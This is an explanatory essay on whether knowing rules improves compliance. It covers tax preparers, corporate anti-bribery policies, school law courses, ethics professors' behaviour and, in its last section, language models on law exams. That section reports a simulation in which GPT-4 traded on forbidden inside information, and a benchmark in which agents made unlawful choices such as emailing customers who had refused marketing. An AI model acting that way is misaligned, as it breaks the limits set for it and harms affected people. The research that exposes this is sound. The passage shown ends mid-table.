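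Messages also worked better, by 2.7 points, on people who were already late. These people had an obvious obligation, often for a known amount, so their response gives little reason to expect that a letter would persuade a business owner to report income the authority does not know about.

The true effects are probably smaller than the averages. Antinyan and Asatryan found signs that researchers were more likely to report positive and statistically significant results. The least precise estimates tended to be positive, when they should have been scattered in both directions, and an unusual number of results fell just above the thresholds for statistical significance. Antinyan and Asatryan also cite a comparison of trials on many subjects, in which the effects in trials by specialist government and consultancy teams were only about a sixth as large as those in academic trials. Publication bias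 explained much of the difference.

### Paid preparers and ambiguous rules

Professional tax preparers know much more tax law than most of their clients, so studying the returns they prepare is one way to learn how expert knowledge affects compliance. Preparers might improve compliance where the rules are clear, because they know which income to include and which forms to file. They might reduce compliance where the rules are ambiguous, by suggesting claims that a less knowledgeable taxpayer would not have considered.

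Suppose the translator takes a trip that is partly work and partly holiday, and the law does not clearly say whether she can deduct the 2,000 it cost. At a tax rate of 20 per cent, the deduction would save her 400. Her preparer thinks the tax authority checks one such return in 20 and would reject the claim in 60 per cent of those checks. If it rejects the claim, she must pay the 400 plus a penalty of 100. The expected cost of claiming is 0.05 × 0.6 × 500 = 15, so she has an incentive to claim, because she gains 385 on average.

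Without the preparer, she might have left the deduction out to be safe. Whether the claim was lawful would depend on the authority's rules, but in 19 cases out of 20 nobody would check. Records of violations would therefore be very weak evidence of whether the preparer had made her more compliant.

Many taxpayers who hire a preparer seem to want accuracy. Kirchler reviews surveys in which taxpayers said they used a professional because they were unsure of the law and did not want to make mistakes. Only a minority wanted creative or aggressive advice. Preparers, however, tended to think their clients mainly wanted to pay as little as possible. A preparer who makes this mistake may suggest a risky claim that the client never asked for.

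Clients' financial position can also affect whether they follow professional advice. In a 2001 experiment that Kirchler describes, participants read about an ambiguous deduction for business travel, which their tax preparer advised them to claim. Those who expected a refund followed the advice less often than those who still owed tax, although the rule and the advice were the same for both groups. This fits a theory in which people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

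Some evidence from real audits favours paid preparers. Kirchler reports that Hite and Hasseldine compared US returns audited at the tax authority's offices and found significantly fewer adjustments on those completed by paid preparers than on those people had completed themselves. Preparers may have prevented mistakes, particularly where the rules were clear. But people who hire a preparer may already be more careful, and auditors may find it harder to reject a claim that a professional has documented well.

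Researchers also cannot tell from the total number of adjustments whether preparers affect compliance with clear and ambiguous rules differently. If preparers prevented ten simple mistakes and added three doubtful claims, their clients' returns would need fewer corrections overall, even though compliance on ambiguous items had worsened. Researchers would need to classify each item on a return by how clear the rule was, then compare taxpayers with similar incomes and opportunities to hide them.

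Professional ethics may restrain some preparers. In one survey of Australian practitioners that Kirchler cites, more than half said there were many opportunities for unethical activities, but only about a fifth agreed that their peers engaged in them. These are opinions about colleagues, so they don't show how often misconduct happened, but they do suggest that practitioners see a difference between knowing how to break the rules and breaking them.

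### Why tax officials are a difficult comparison

Tax officials know tax law and must also pay tax themselves, but if they complied more than the general public, their knowledge would be only one possible explanation. They may face harsher sanctions, including losing their jobs, and people willing to work for a tax authority may already have different attitudes to tax.

Officials also receive most of their income as wages. In the 1988 US figures, taxpayers reported almost all of their wages, whatever they knew about the law. Comparing officials with the whole population would therefore overstate the effect of their knowledge, because the population includes self-employed people, who have many more opportunities to hide income. A fairer comparison would be with other public employees who earn similar salaries and could also lose their jobs for evading tax. Researchers would learn most from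 whether officials report income from outside their main job, because the tax authority is less likely to know about it.

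## Employees and students: what happens when rules are taught

Tax officials differ from other taxpayers in many ways besides what they know. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who is taught the rules. They have done this with employees, law students and schoolchildren, then looked at how the participants behaved.

### An anti-bribery policy at a technology company

Köbis, Oded and colleagues (2025), in *Is Less More*, ran an online field experiment with 1,235 employees of an international technology company. The company was preparing to introduce its first anti-corruption policy, according to Radical Compliance's *Study*, a trade blog's account of the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned employees to four groups of roughly equal size:

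- The first group received a traditional 19-page policy in standard legal language.
- The second received a two-page version of it.
- The third received a single page with an illustrated overview of the essential rules.
- The control group received no policy.

The shorter versions tested whether employees learn little from company rules because the documents are too long and complicated. Employees could read for as long as they wanted, then took a multiple-choice test. One question described four situations, and employees had to pick the one that was not a warning sign of bribery under the policy.

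Participants also answered questions about social norms and played a bribery game with real stakes, so a corrupt choice could benefit them. But players do not risk dismissal or prosecution, and they may behave differently when negotiating a contract.

None of the three policies improved employees' knowledge or reduced corrupt choices compared with no policy, and the results did not differ between the three formats. If the groups were equal in size, comparing everyone who received a policy with the control group would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations in test scores. It could also have detected a difference of about nine percentage points in corrupt choices, if around half of the employees chose corruptly. The policies may have had smaller effects.

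The control group probably already knew something about the subject. The company had published a new code of conduct several months earlier, and most adults have some idea of what bribery is. The policy may have added little on the points the test covered.

### Why the result says little about knowledge itself

A company that relies on written policies assumes that employees will learn the rules from them and that this knowledge will improve their conduct. The effect of a policy that works in this way is:

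effect on conduct = gain in knowledge × effect of each unit of knowledge on conduct

Suppose a policy raises test scores by 10 points, and each extra point reduces the share of employees who choose corruptly by half a percentage point. That share would then fall by 5 percentage points. In the experiment, handing out the rules barely changed employees' knowledge of them, so any resulting change in conduct would also be roughly zero, however strongly knowledge affects conduct. The trial therefore cannot show what employees would have done if they had learned the rules.

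Radical Compliance's *More Thoughts on Policies* cautions that this was one study of one policy at one company. The employees also only read a document, and a course with discussion and corrections might teach them more. For example, police trainees who had just finished an intensive course on search law did well on a test of it.

Companies may have other reasons to issue policies. Readers told the blog that a written policy lets a company say it informed everyone and justify dismissing people who break the rules. Companies can also prevent some violations without teaching the rule. For example, an accounts system can block payment to a supplier until the company has completed its background checks. Employees who have never heard of the rule will still comply, which counts against the claim that people must know a rule to obey it.

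### What employees think is normal

Employees' beliefs about what was normal predicted their behaviour much better than the policy they had received. In the game, those who thought bribery was normal were more likely to engage in it. These beliefs also influenced their answers on the knowledge test. The researchers, quoted by Radical Compliance, write that even people who have studied the rules fall back on perceived norms to answer questions about them. Darley and colleagues similarly found that the Americans they surveyed had inferred their state's law from their own opinions.

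These results fit the stand-in explanation. If perceived norms affect both test answers and corrupt choices, high scorers may behave better than low scorers even if neither group learned anything from the policy.

But the link between perceived norms and conduct may not be causal, because the researchers did not assign employees' beliefs at random. Someone willing to pay a bribe may justify the choice by saying that everyone does it. People may also assume that others would act as they would. A better test would change what people believe about their peers and then observe how they behave.

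### Integrity training for Ukrainian law students

*Anti-corruption and compliance policies* (Grabher-Meyer, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of East Anglia, reports a test of this kind. The researchers worked with a justice programme run by the US development agency USAID and randomly assigned undergraduate law students in Ukraine to an integrity course or a control group. All participants later played a bribery game as intermediaries, who could help a corrupt transaction go through. Before the game, randomly chosen students learned that most of their peers had completed the training.

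The course alone did not significantly reduce corrupt behaviour. Students who heard about their peers' training behaved more ethically, whether or not they had taken the course. They also overestimated how honest the training had made their peers, and Grabher-Meyer concludes that they were conforming to a norm they had misperceived.

This is stronger evidence that perceived norms affect conduct, because students inclined to take bribes were as likely as other students to receive the information. The message may have worked partly in other ways, such as by reminding students about integrity or letting them guess what the researchers hoped to see. But students' beliefs about their peers also changed, which fits the norms explanation. If that explanation is right, the effect may not last, since students who discover that their peers are less honest than they thought may return to their earlier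 behaviour.

The experiment is a weaker test of legal knowledge because law students almost certainly knew that bribery was illegal before the course and may have learned little new law from it. The main results also include any students who were assigned to the course but did not attend, so the effect on those who attended could be larger.

U4's *The effectiveness of integrity led anti-corruption interventions* (2022), a short research briefing, found little evidence that integrity training, integrity awards or codes of conduct work. That may be partly because few good studies exist.

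Other things besides perceived norms also influence compliance. In another experiment in the thesis, participants acted as suppliers in a simulated supply chain and decided how closely to monitor their own suppliers. The researchers varied how a buyer asked them to comply with its requirements. Participants kept monitoring strictly when the buyer relied on deterrence, but monitored less strictly when its tone was collaborative. They seem to have responded to the consequences they expected, as the bad man would.

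### Law lessons for American schoolchildren

Law courses in American schools help answer the question that the company trial left open, because the pupils who took them did learn about the law. *Law-Related Education as a Delinquency Prevention Strategy* (Johnson and Hunter, 1985) evaluated these courses in six states between 1981 and 1983, comparing 61 law classes with 44 classes in subjects such as civics, government and history at the same 32 schools. The law courses usually lasted a semester, and many included mock trials and visits from police officers or lawyers.

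Pupils completed questionnaires at the start and end of the semester. The fullest version included 21 questions about how often they had committed 11 types of offence, ranging from breaking school rules to car theft. The researchers promised confidentiality and told pupils that anyone on the research team who disclosed their answers could be fined $10,000.

Johnson and Hunter chose self-reports over official records because records miss most offences. They also noted a suggestion that law lessons might teach pupils how to avoid getting caught, which would make official records misleading. Self-reports avoid this problem, but a pupil who has spent a semester working with a friendly police officer may be less willing to admit to vandalism, even on a confidential form.

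Pupils' knowledge of the law rose in virtually every law class, but their conduct did not always improve. Observers visited seven of the ten law classes in the 1981 study and rated their prospects for improving pupils' attitudes to the law, attachment to school and relationships with peers. The table compares their ratings with the changes in offending, measured against comparison classes:

| Class | Observers' rating, out of 15 | Change in self-reported offending |
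|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | Fell for 4 types of offence |
| B | 14 | Fell for 5 types |
| G | 11 | Fell for 2 types |
| F | 9 | Fell for 1 type |
| C | 8 | Rose for 5 types |
| D | 8 | Rose for 7 types |
| E | 6 | Fell for 2 types and rose for 2 |

The observers rated the classes without knowing the pupils' results, so their ratings seem to reflect something important about the teaching. Differences in knowledge do not explain the pattern. Johnson and Hunter report that pupils in the least successful classes gained about as much knowledge as those in the most successful ones. Legal knowledge was therefore not enough to improve conduct, although it may still have helped where the teaching was good.

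In class D, the teacher told pupils that getting justice depended on their lawyers and what they could afford to pay, and that a high percentage of the local police were "killing blacks". Johnson and Hunter found that classes with mostly unfavourable results tended to present the law as unfair and the police as brutal, and they recommended a more balanced picture. Some of what these pupils heard may have been true, in which case accurate knowledge of the legal system may have made them less willing to obey the law. But one class is weak evidence, and schools sometimes placed a disproportionate number of known troublemakers in law classes.

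### Where delinquency fell

The best evidence comes from a junior high school in Colorado, where researchers randomly assigned ninth-graders to a law course or a civics course. In 1982 the law pupils reported less offending than the civics pupils in six of ten categories. Sixteen months later the difference remained in four of the six, and in three of those it had grown. But the researchers could find only 54 of the original 118 pupils for the follow-up. The remaining law and civics pupils had been similar at the start on all but one measure, so the loss of the others may not have distorted the comparison much.

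The school repeated the experiment in 1983 with nine law classes, taught by two teachers. The 239 law pupils reported an average of about 2.7 fewer breaches of school rules each over the semester than the civics pupils did, or about 648 fewer in total. Many of these would have been acts that are not crimes, such as cheating on a test or skipping school.

Five of the 11 types of offence improved in at least four of the 21 law classes that the researchers studied that year. The table shows how many classes improved at the Colorado school and elsewhere, worked out from the published percentages:

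| Type of offence | Colorado school (9 classes) | Other schools (12 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor fraud, such as not paying for food or films | 9 | 4 |
| Going out with a group that planned to fight or break the law | 9 | 3 |
| Breaking school rules | 9 | 3 |
| Drinking alcohol | 9 | 0 |
| Vandalism | 4 | 3 |

Violence against other pupils, minor theft, drug use and the most serious offences improved in fewer than four classes. Serious offences are rare at this age, so the study could easily have missed an effect on them.

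Most of the improvements were at the Colorado school. The researchers analysed each teacher's classes together, so the nine classes there provide only two separate results. Random assignment made the law and civics pupils similar but not their teachers, so pupils may have responded to the personalities of two particular teachers. The district later ran another randomised experiment at its other two junior high schools, with new law teachers, and Johnson and Hunter report larger effects there than at the first school.

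### How much depended on the teaching

Johnson and Hunter conclude that law lessons can reduce delinquency if schools teach them well. In 1983 every class rated highest for instruction had favourable results on 22 of the 30 outcomes that improved most often. Good instruction meant telling pupils the aim of each lesson, giving clear directions and checking that the whole class had understood before moving on.

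Judging by the published percentages, the nine classes with the highest ratings for instruction were the nine at the Colorado school. That school also had an enthusiastic principal and unusual help from the police. Eight officers took part, and at least one joined each law class three days a week. Comparing these classes with the rest therefore can't separate the effect of good instruction from that of the school's other advantages. The 1981 ratings are better evidence that teaching matters, but they cover only seven classes.

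Comparing law and civics pupils within the Colorado school avoids some of this difficulty. The civics teachers had trained in similar teaching methods, so good teaching alone probably does not explain why the law pupils did better. But the law pupils also took part in mock trials, rode along on police patrols and got to know officers. The experiment shows that the whole course improved self-reported conduct, but not how much legal knowledge contributed.

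In about half of the 21 classes in 1983, pupils became more favourable towards the police, and in a similar share they were more likely to feel that their school treated them fairly. The researchers had also expected law lessons to reduce contact with delinquent peers, but this happened in fewer than four classes, so the courses do not seem to have worked mainly by changing pupils' friends.

Vandalism fell by about one act per pupil in one Colorado teacher's classes but not in the other's. Observers' notes show that the first teacher had spent two lessons on the subject. In one, pupils discussed how people use Halloween as an excuse for damaging property. In the other, they came to see vandalism as disloyal to their school. The pupils presumably already knew that vandalism was illegal, so the lessons may have given them other reasons to avoid it.

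## Ethics professors: moral expertise and everyday behaviour

Ethics professors spend their careers studying reasons to behave well. The Colorado lessons on vandalism may have given pupils reasons of this kind. Schwitzgebel, a philosopher quoted by Inside Higher Ed, thought it reasonable to expect people who care deeply about morality to act on it.

Ethicists are a useful comparison because no exam or regulator selects them for good conduct. Lawyers must pass the bar exam and show good character, and they can lose their licences. Ethicists need a doctorate and publications, but they face no cut score that could obscure the link between knowledge and conduct. Researchers can also compare them with other philosophers, who have similar jobs, salaries and education.

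The comparison is limited partly because people choose to become ethicists, and those who do may differ from their colleagues from the start. Other professors also know that they should return library books, so the studies test what expert knowledge of norms adds to ordinary knowledge, not what happens when people have no knowledge of them.

### Library books, votes and courtesy

Most of the research comes from Schwitzgebel and a fellow philosopher, Joshua Rust. For the first study, *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?*, Schwitzgebel looked up 275 philosophy titles in 32 US and British academic library systems in late 2006. He chose books that few people other than specialists and advanced students would borrow. Among copies that were off the shelf, 8.5 per cent of the ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent of the other philosophy books. That was 66 ethics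 books; at the lower rate, it would have been about 44.

Classic ethics texts were also missing about twice as often as other philosophy classics (16.7 per cent against 8.4 per cent), but undergraduates probably borrow many of the ethics texts. Only 7.0 per cent of the off-shelf ethics books in four law libraries were missing, which does not support some philosophers' suggestion that law students and law professors were to blame. Library records cannot show who lost a book or whether anyone stole it. Readers of ethics may be poorer, or may lend books to friends more often.

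For later studies, Schwitzgebel, Rust and their collaborators examined voting records in five US states and watched audiences at meetings of the American Philosophical Association (APA). They checked whether people on the programmes of one APA division's meetings from 2006 to 2008 had paid their registration fees. They also sent professors more than 3,000 emails that appeared to come from undergraduates, asking about matters such as office hours and future courses. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, give these results:

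| Measure | Ethicists, ethics books or ethics sessions | Other philosophers, books or sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure books missing, of those off the shelf | 8.5% | 5.7% |
| Public elections voted in per year | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Audible talking during a presentation, per 1,000 audience-hours | 10 | 9 |
| Entrances and exits with a noisy door | 18% | 24% |
| Audience members who left a cup behind | 17% | 18% |
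| Audience members who left rubbish behind | 12% | 12% |
| Participants recorded as paying the registration fee | 74% | 76% |
| Student emails answered | 62% | 59% |

Only the difference in missing books was statistically significant. Ethics audiences seemed to slam doors less, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared typical sessions instead of counting every slam. People at sessions on environmental ethics left less rubbish (3 per cent against 12 per cent), though the lower figure is only two of 67 people.

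Colleagues did not see much difference either. At an APA meeting in 2007, Schwitzgebel and Rust asked 136 people how ethicists behave compared with other philosophers. About 35 per cent said better, 46 per cent said the same and 19 per cent said worse. They asked another 125 people to rate two colleagues in their own department, an ethicist and a specialist in metaphysics or epistemology, both chosen by alphabetical order. Forty-four per cent rated the ethicist higher and 30 per cent rated the ethicist lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

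Many of these studies were too small to detect a modest difference, so Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 measures, including several from a survey. Ethicists broke the assumed norm in 20.8 per cent of observations, compared with 21.1 per cent for other philosophers. The margin of error for the difference runs from ethicists doing 1.5 percentage points better to 0.8 points worse.

That range is too narrow for the evidence. The combined figure gives most weight to conference behaviour and emails, because those studies had the most observations. When the researchers weighted every measure equally, the rates were 30.1 and 31.0 per cent, again with no sign of a difference. They acknowledge that ethicists may behave better in some ways and worse in others that the studies did not measure, such as how gently ethicists speak to their children.

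### What ethicists say and what they do

In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) used a survey to compare professors' moral opinions with their conduct. They analysed replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. Respondents first rated actions on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good, then answered questions about their own behaviour. For some respondents, the researchers already had voting records, APA membership lists and replies to the fake student emails.

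Checking self-reports against these records showed that they can be unreliable. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, an earlier draft of the survey paper, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) report that 122 professors claimed to answer every student email and had received all three of the researchers' messages, but only 31 per cent of them had answered all three. Among philosophers missing from the APA membership list, 44 per cent of ethicists and 39 per cent of the others said they were members. Ethicists' self-reports were no more accurate than those of their colleagues.

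Professors' opinions about answering email also did not predict whether they answered it. Those who thought it bad not to reply consistently to students' emails answered 63 per cent of the messages, compared with 61 per cent for those who did not think it bad.

Ethicists expressed more demanding views on some subjects. Only 9 per cent thought the typical professor had no duty to give to charity, compared with about a quarter of other philosophers and about a quarter of professors outside philosophy. Yet 66 per cent of ethicists reported giving at least 3 per cent of their income, close to the 63 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Other philosophers reported giving less. However, they were the only group to respond noticeably more often when the researchers promised half the professors a $10 donation to charity for completing the survey.

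The largest gap in opinion concerned meat:

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought regularly eating the meat of mammals was bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Had eaten it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they ate it at no meals in a typical week | 27% | 20% | 14% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but the difference in how many had eaten it the evening before could be due to chance. More ethicists claimed to eat no meat, but a question about usual diet is easier to fudge. People who said they ate meat once a week had eaten it the previous evening more often than their answers implied. According to Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019), Schwitzgebel's term "cheeseburger ethics" refers to an imaginary professor who argues for vegetarianism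 and then goes to the cafeteria for a burger.

The figures on eating meat do not show that moral opinions have no effect on conduct, though people often read them that way. Across all three groups, 27 per cent of those who thought eating meat was bad had eaten it the evening before, compared with 47 per cent of everyone else. Ethicists were more likely than professors outside philosophy to hold this opinion, by 41 percentage points. If the opinion caused that whole 20-point gap, ethicists should eat meat less often by about 8 points (0.41 × 20). The actual difference was 8 points (37 per cent compared with 45 per cent).

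The same calculation predicts a difference of only 3 points between ethicists and other philosophers. The survey's margin of error for that comparison was about 10 points either way, so it could not have detected a difference that small. Opinions may therefore have influenced what people ate, but too weakly for a survey of this size to show it clearly. Disliking meat may also have influenced people's opinions by making meat easier to condemn.

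### Surveys in German-speaking countries and China

Schönegger and Wagner repeated the survey in German-speaking countries in 2019. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Hou, Ding and Yu, 2022) reports that Schönegger and Wagner also found that ethicists generally behaved no better than other academics. Ethicists' opinions were less consistently demanding than in the United States, and on some issues more lenient. Vegetarianism was the exception, because ethicists condemned eating meat more strongly and reported behaving accordingly.

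Hou and colleagues then ran a version of the survey in mainland China, adding questions about Confucian virtues such as keeping appointments. They again found few differences in reported conduct. Ethicists said they ate meat at 5.2 meals a week, compared with 6.6 for professors outside philosophy, but the groups did not differ significantly in whether they had eaten meat at their last dinner. Only five of the 368 respondents thought eating meat was bad, so moral condemnation of meat, which is common among American ethicists, cannot explain much of the difference here.

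Ethicists in China also paid their academic society's membership fees more often than professors outside philosophy did (76 per cent against 44), although fewer of them called paying the fees morally good (55 per cent against 71). These figures don't support Hou and colleagues' claim that ethicists' stricter opinions matched their conduct here. The ethicists may have paid more often because societies in different fields have different rules.

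Both replications relied on self-reports, which the American records had shown to be unreliable. The Chinese survey also had a response rate of only 8 per cent, and ethicists were three times as likely to reply as professors outside philosophy. Some questions could not have revealed a difference. For example, all 368 respondents gave the same answer about how often they broke appointments without good reason.

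Respondents in both places tended to think that ethical reflection improves behaviour. In China the average agreement was 7.4 out of 9, and ethicists agreed most.

### Why expertise made so little difference

Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, see these results as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning substantially influences moral opinion and conduct. One possible explanation for the results is rationalisation, in which people find reasons to justify what they already wanted to do. Ethicists may be unusually good at this. For example, an ethicist who wants to keep a library book might argue that nobody else needs it.

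If ethicists rationalise more than other people, their stated opinions should match their conduct more closely, because they will have adjusted their opinions to fit. The voting results fit this prediction. All the groups voted equally often, but the correlation between how highly people valued voting and how often they voted was 0.36 for ethicists, 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for other professors. For charity, however, the correlation between what people thought a professor should give and what they said they gave was lower for ethicists (0.33) than for professors outside philosophy (0.62).

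Over all the measures, the correlations were 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors, and the differences could be due to chance. Rationalisation also fits badly with the answers on meat, because many ethicists condemned eating it even though they had eaten it the night before and could easily have called it harmless. A more damaging form of rationalisation, which frees people to behave worse than they otherwise would, might explain the missing library books, but it would not explain why ethicists did about as well as the other groups on nearly every other measure.

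Another explanation is that most people aim to be about as good as their peers, a view that Hou and colleagues take from a 2019 work by Schwitzgebel. On this account, an ethicist who concludes that everyone should give 10 per cent to charity learns that her colleagues, like her, give less, so she keeps giving what they give. This fits the American results on charity and meat better than rationalisation does, because it allows opinions to become stricter while conduct stays the same.

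Almost any finding of no difference would fit this explanation. None of the surveys asked ethicists how they thought their colleagues behaved, so the surveys could not test whether those beliefs guided the ethicists' own conduct. Such beliefs did predict bribery among the technology company's employees. Researchers could test the explanation directly by telling some ethicists how much their colleagues actually give and then checking whether their own giving changed.

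Critics could also object that the behaviours were too trivial or too remote from what ethicists study. Few philosophers write about paper cups, and an expert on justice in war may never have thought about when to answer email. This objection is reasonable for the conference studies but much weaker for charity and meat, which ethicists discuss at length and often take firm positions on. In the American survey, applied ethicists also behaved no differently from ethicists who studied more abstract questions, although the groups were small. However, none of the measures covers serious wrongdoing such as fraud or harassment, so the objection remains strong in that respect.

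Ethicists might also have started out worse than their colleagues and used reflection to catch up. Professions do attract particular kinds of people, so this is possible even if it sounds contrived. Schwitzgebel cites research at the University of Zurich in which economics students gave less to charity than other students from the start of their degrees, and further study did not widen the gap. Hou and colleagues add that being an ethicist is not the same as reflecting on one's own life. A study that assigns ethics teaching at random, or at least compares similar groups, avoids both problems.

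### Classes on the ethics of eating meat

Until recently there was little evidence on whether ethics classes affect students' behaviour. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two economics studies of student donations that he could reanalyse. They suggested no overall effect, but he thought there was too little research to draw a conclusion.

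In an experiment reported in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read a philosophy article on its topic, could watch a related video and had a 50-minute discussion with a teaching assistant. The researchers measured students' behaviour outside the classroom without relying on self-reports.

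Students who had studied the ethics of meat bought less of it, according to preliminary results reported in Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*. Meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent of their spending on university meal plans, with no sign of a return to old habits in the two months of data. A fall of that size could come from about one in seven students giving up meat entirely, or from many students eating slightly less. Meal-plan records do not show what anyone ate elsewhere.

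One short piece of teaching thus seems to have changed behaviour more than a career in ethics did, perhaps partly because many students had never considered the arguments, whereas philosophers have usually heard them whether or not they specialise in ethics. The two findings may also conflict less than they appear to, because a fall of 7 points is smaller than the margin of error in the survey of professors, which could easily have missed an effect of that size.

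It is harder to say which part of the teaching worked. The article gave students an argument, but the video may have upset them, and the discussion may have shown them that their classmates or teaching assistant disapproved of meat. The lesson may also just have made them think about meat when they next ordered lunch. Comparing students who watched the video with those who didn't would not settle whether the video had an effect, because watching was optional and students already worried about animals may have been more likely to watch.

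In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) report a second experiment with 730 students. All of them read an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels and joined a small-group discussion, and half also saw a campaign video with footage from factory farms. The researchers found that students ate less meat afterwards. This design can measure what the video adds, but it cannot separate the effect of the argument from that of the discussion, since every student had both. Separating them would require giving some students only the article and others only a discussion.

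Schwitzgebel and colleagues also cite a separate 2020 study by Jalil and colleagues, in which students bought less meat after being taught about the ethics of eating it. So the effect does not seem to depend on one set of teachers. These experiments show that teaching changed conduct, but not that the students who understood the arguments best changed the most.

### From moral knowledge to legal knowledge

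Moral knowledge is only a partial proxy for legal knowledge, because the law adds penalties. An ethicist who eats meat faces no fine, so learning more ethics cannot change the penalty she expects. The studies of ethicists therefore don't show how people behave after learning a penalty, as the French offenders did at their trials.

Law also gives researchers a firmer standard than ethics does, because it has fixed texts and courts that decide what they mean. Someone who disagrees with a tax rule still owes the tax. But ethicists disagree about whether eating meat is wrong at all, so a philosopher who eats it may be following her considered view. Researchers who count this as bad conduct will understate how closely ethicists follow their own principles. Studies of ethicists also provide little evidence about obedience to technical rules, such as tax deadlines, that nobody could work out from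 conscience.

The registration fees and library books are the closest parallels to law, because in both cases an institution had set a definite rule. Ethicists were no better than other philosophers at paying the fees, and borrowers of ethics books seem to have been worse than other borrowers at returning them. Nearly everyone involved already knew these rules, so greater expertise could prevent few violations caused by ignorance. The same is probably true of theft from clients by lawyers, since nearly all lawyers know it is forbidden.

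The meat experiments are more like an ethics course for new investment advisers, since both give beginners reasons they may not have considered. Teaching seems to have changed conduct in both cases, though advisers with years of experience were the least receptive. Rationalisation may be a greater danger in law than in ethics, because a lawyer who wants to justify a doubtful act can search for a statute or precedent that seems to permit it, and may persuade a court as well as herself.

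## Language models that pass law exams, and what they have done

Language models learn from text that includes statutes, judgments and legal textbooks, and some have passed the exams that lawyers take. Companies also run them as agents, with tools for actions such as sending emails or running code. Researchers can therefore compare what a model can say about the law with what it does while doing a task.

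### The GPT-4 bar exam claim

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a score of 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile of test takers. The previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 213, around the 10th percentile.

*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports GPT-4's results on official multiple-choice questions from past exams and on the essays and practical tasks from July 2022. OpenAI checked that the questions were not in the model's training data. GPT-4 answered 75.7 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with an average of 68 per cent for human candidates. It did much better on contracts (88.1 per cent) than on civil procedure (61.1 per cent). Katz and colleagues put its total score at about 297, and 270 is enough to pass in the vast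 majority of states that use this exam.

The percentile was less reliable than the score. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI had given no source for it. The figure matches a chart for the February exam in Illinois, but most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, so they are a weak group to compare with. Martínez estimated where GPT-4 would rank in stronger groups:

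| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took the July exam | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row lists the 45th percentile, but his abstract lists the 48th. Either way, GPT-4 ranked slightly below the middle of the people who passed, and well below it on the written parts.

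Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result and did not dispute that 298 was a passing score, but he questioned how Katz and colleagues had graded the written answers, which count for half of the total. He also pointed out that GPT-4 in effect took an open-book exam, because it had learned from so much text, while human candidates have to rely on memory.

### Law exams and legal tasks in 2026

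Law professors at the University of Maryland have tested newer models on their final exams and graded the models' answers on the same curve as their students'. According to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model earned grades from A+ to B in spring 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5 earned two A+s, a B+ and five grades in between. The professors called this a good performance but "far short of superhuman", and said that by some measures GPT-5.5 may have done worse than o3. A grading curve cannot show improvement beyond an A+, but six of GPT-5.5's eight grades were below that.

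Models do much worse on complete pieces of legal work than on exams. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, gave several models legal tasks and counted a task as passed only if the answer met every requirement on an expert's list. In Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 7.1 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 2.1 per cent.

Other tests give much higher scores because they award partial credit. In Mercor's *Best AI models for Big Law associates* (2026), the leading model, Fable 5.1, averaged 78.7 per cent on 100 tasks typical of junior lawyers at large firms. The two results are compatible. If a task had 11 requirements and a model had a 78.7 per cent chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all 11 only about 7 per cent of the time.

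Both of these results came from companies with products to sell, as did a test on actual bar exam questions. LawNext's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 200-question comparison by Descrybe, which launched its own legal AI system the same day. Descrybe graded the models' reasoning as well as their answers, which is useful because a model can pick the right answer for the wrong reason.

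Models may also know a rule without reliably noticing when it applies. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), a research survey, reports that agents often failed to adjust their reasoning when researchers removed or altered key facts in a case. An agent with this weakness could explain a rule correctly in an exam and still fail to notice that it applies in a slightly unfamiliar situation at work.

### Ordinary requests with an unlawful option

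Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4, which passed the bar exam that year, act as a stock trader in a simulation, under pressure to make money. The model received inside information about a company and traded on it, although it had been told that this was forbidden. This was an early demonstration that a model can break a rule it has just been given, but the researchers designed the situation to elicit such conduct, so the result doesn't show how common it is in ordinary use.

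*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) instead tested agents on harmless requests that they could carry out lawfully or unlawfully. Its 600 requests, expanded from 60 by rewording, covered data protection, copyright, competition, consumer protection, discrimination and scientific misconduct. In an invented example, an agent asked to email customers about a new product could leave out those who had refused marketing, or write to everyone.

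The researchers ran each request ten times on each of seven models and compared the agents' actions with a list based on EU legislation. They counted a run as unlawful if the agent made even one unlawful choice.

| Model | Lawful runs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.3% | 46.1–64.5% |
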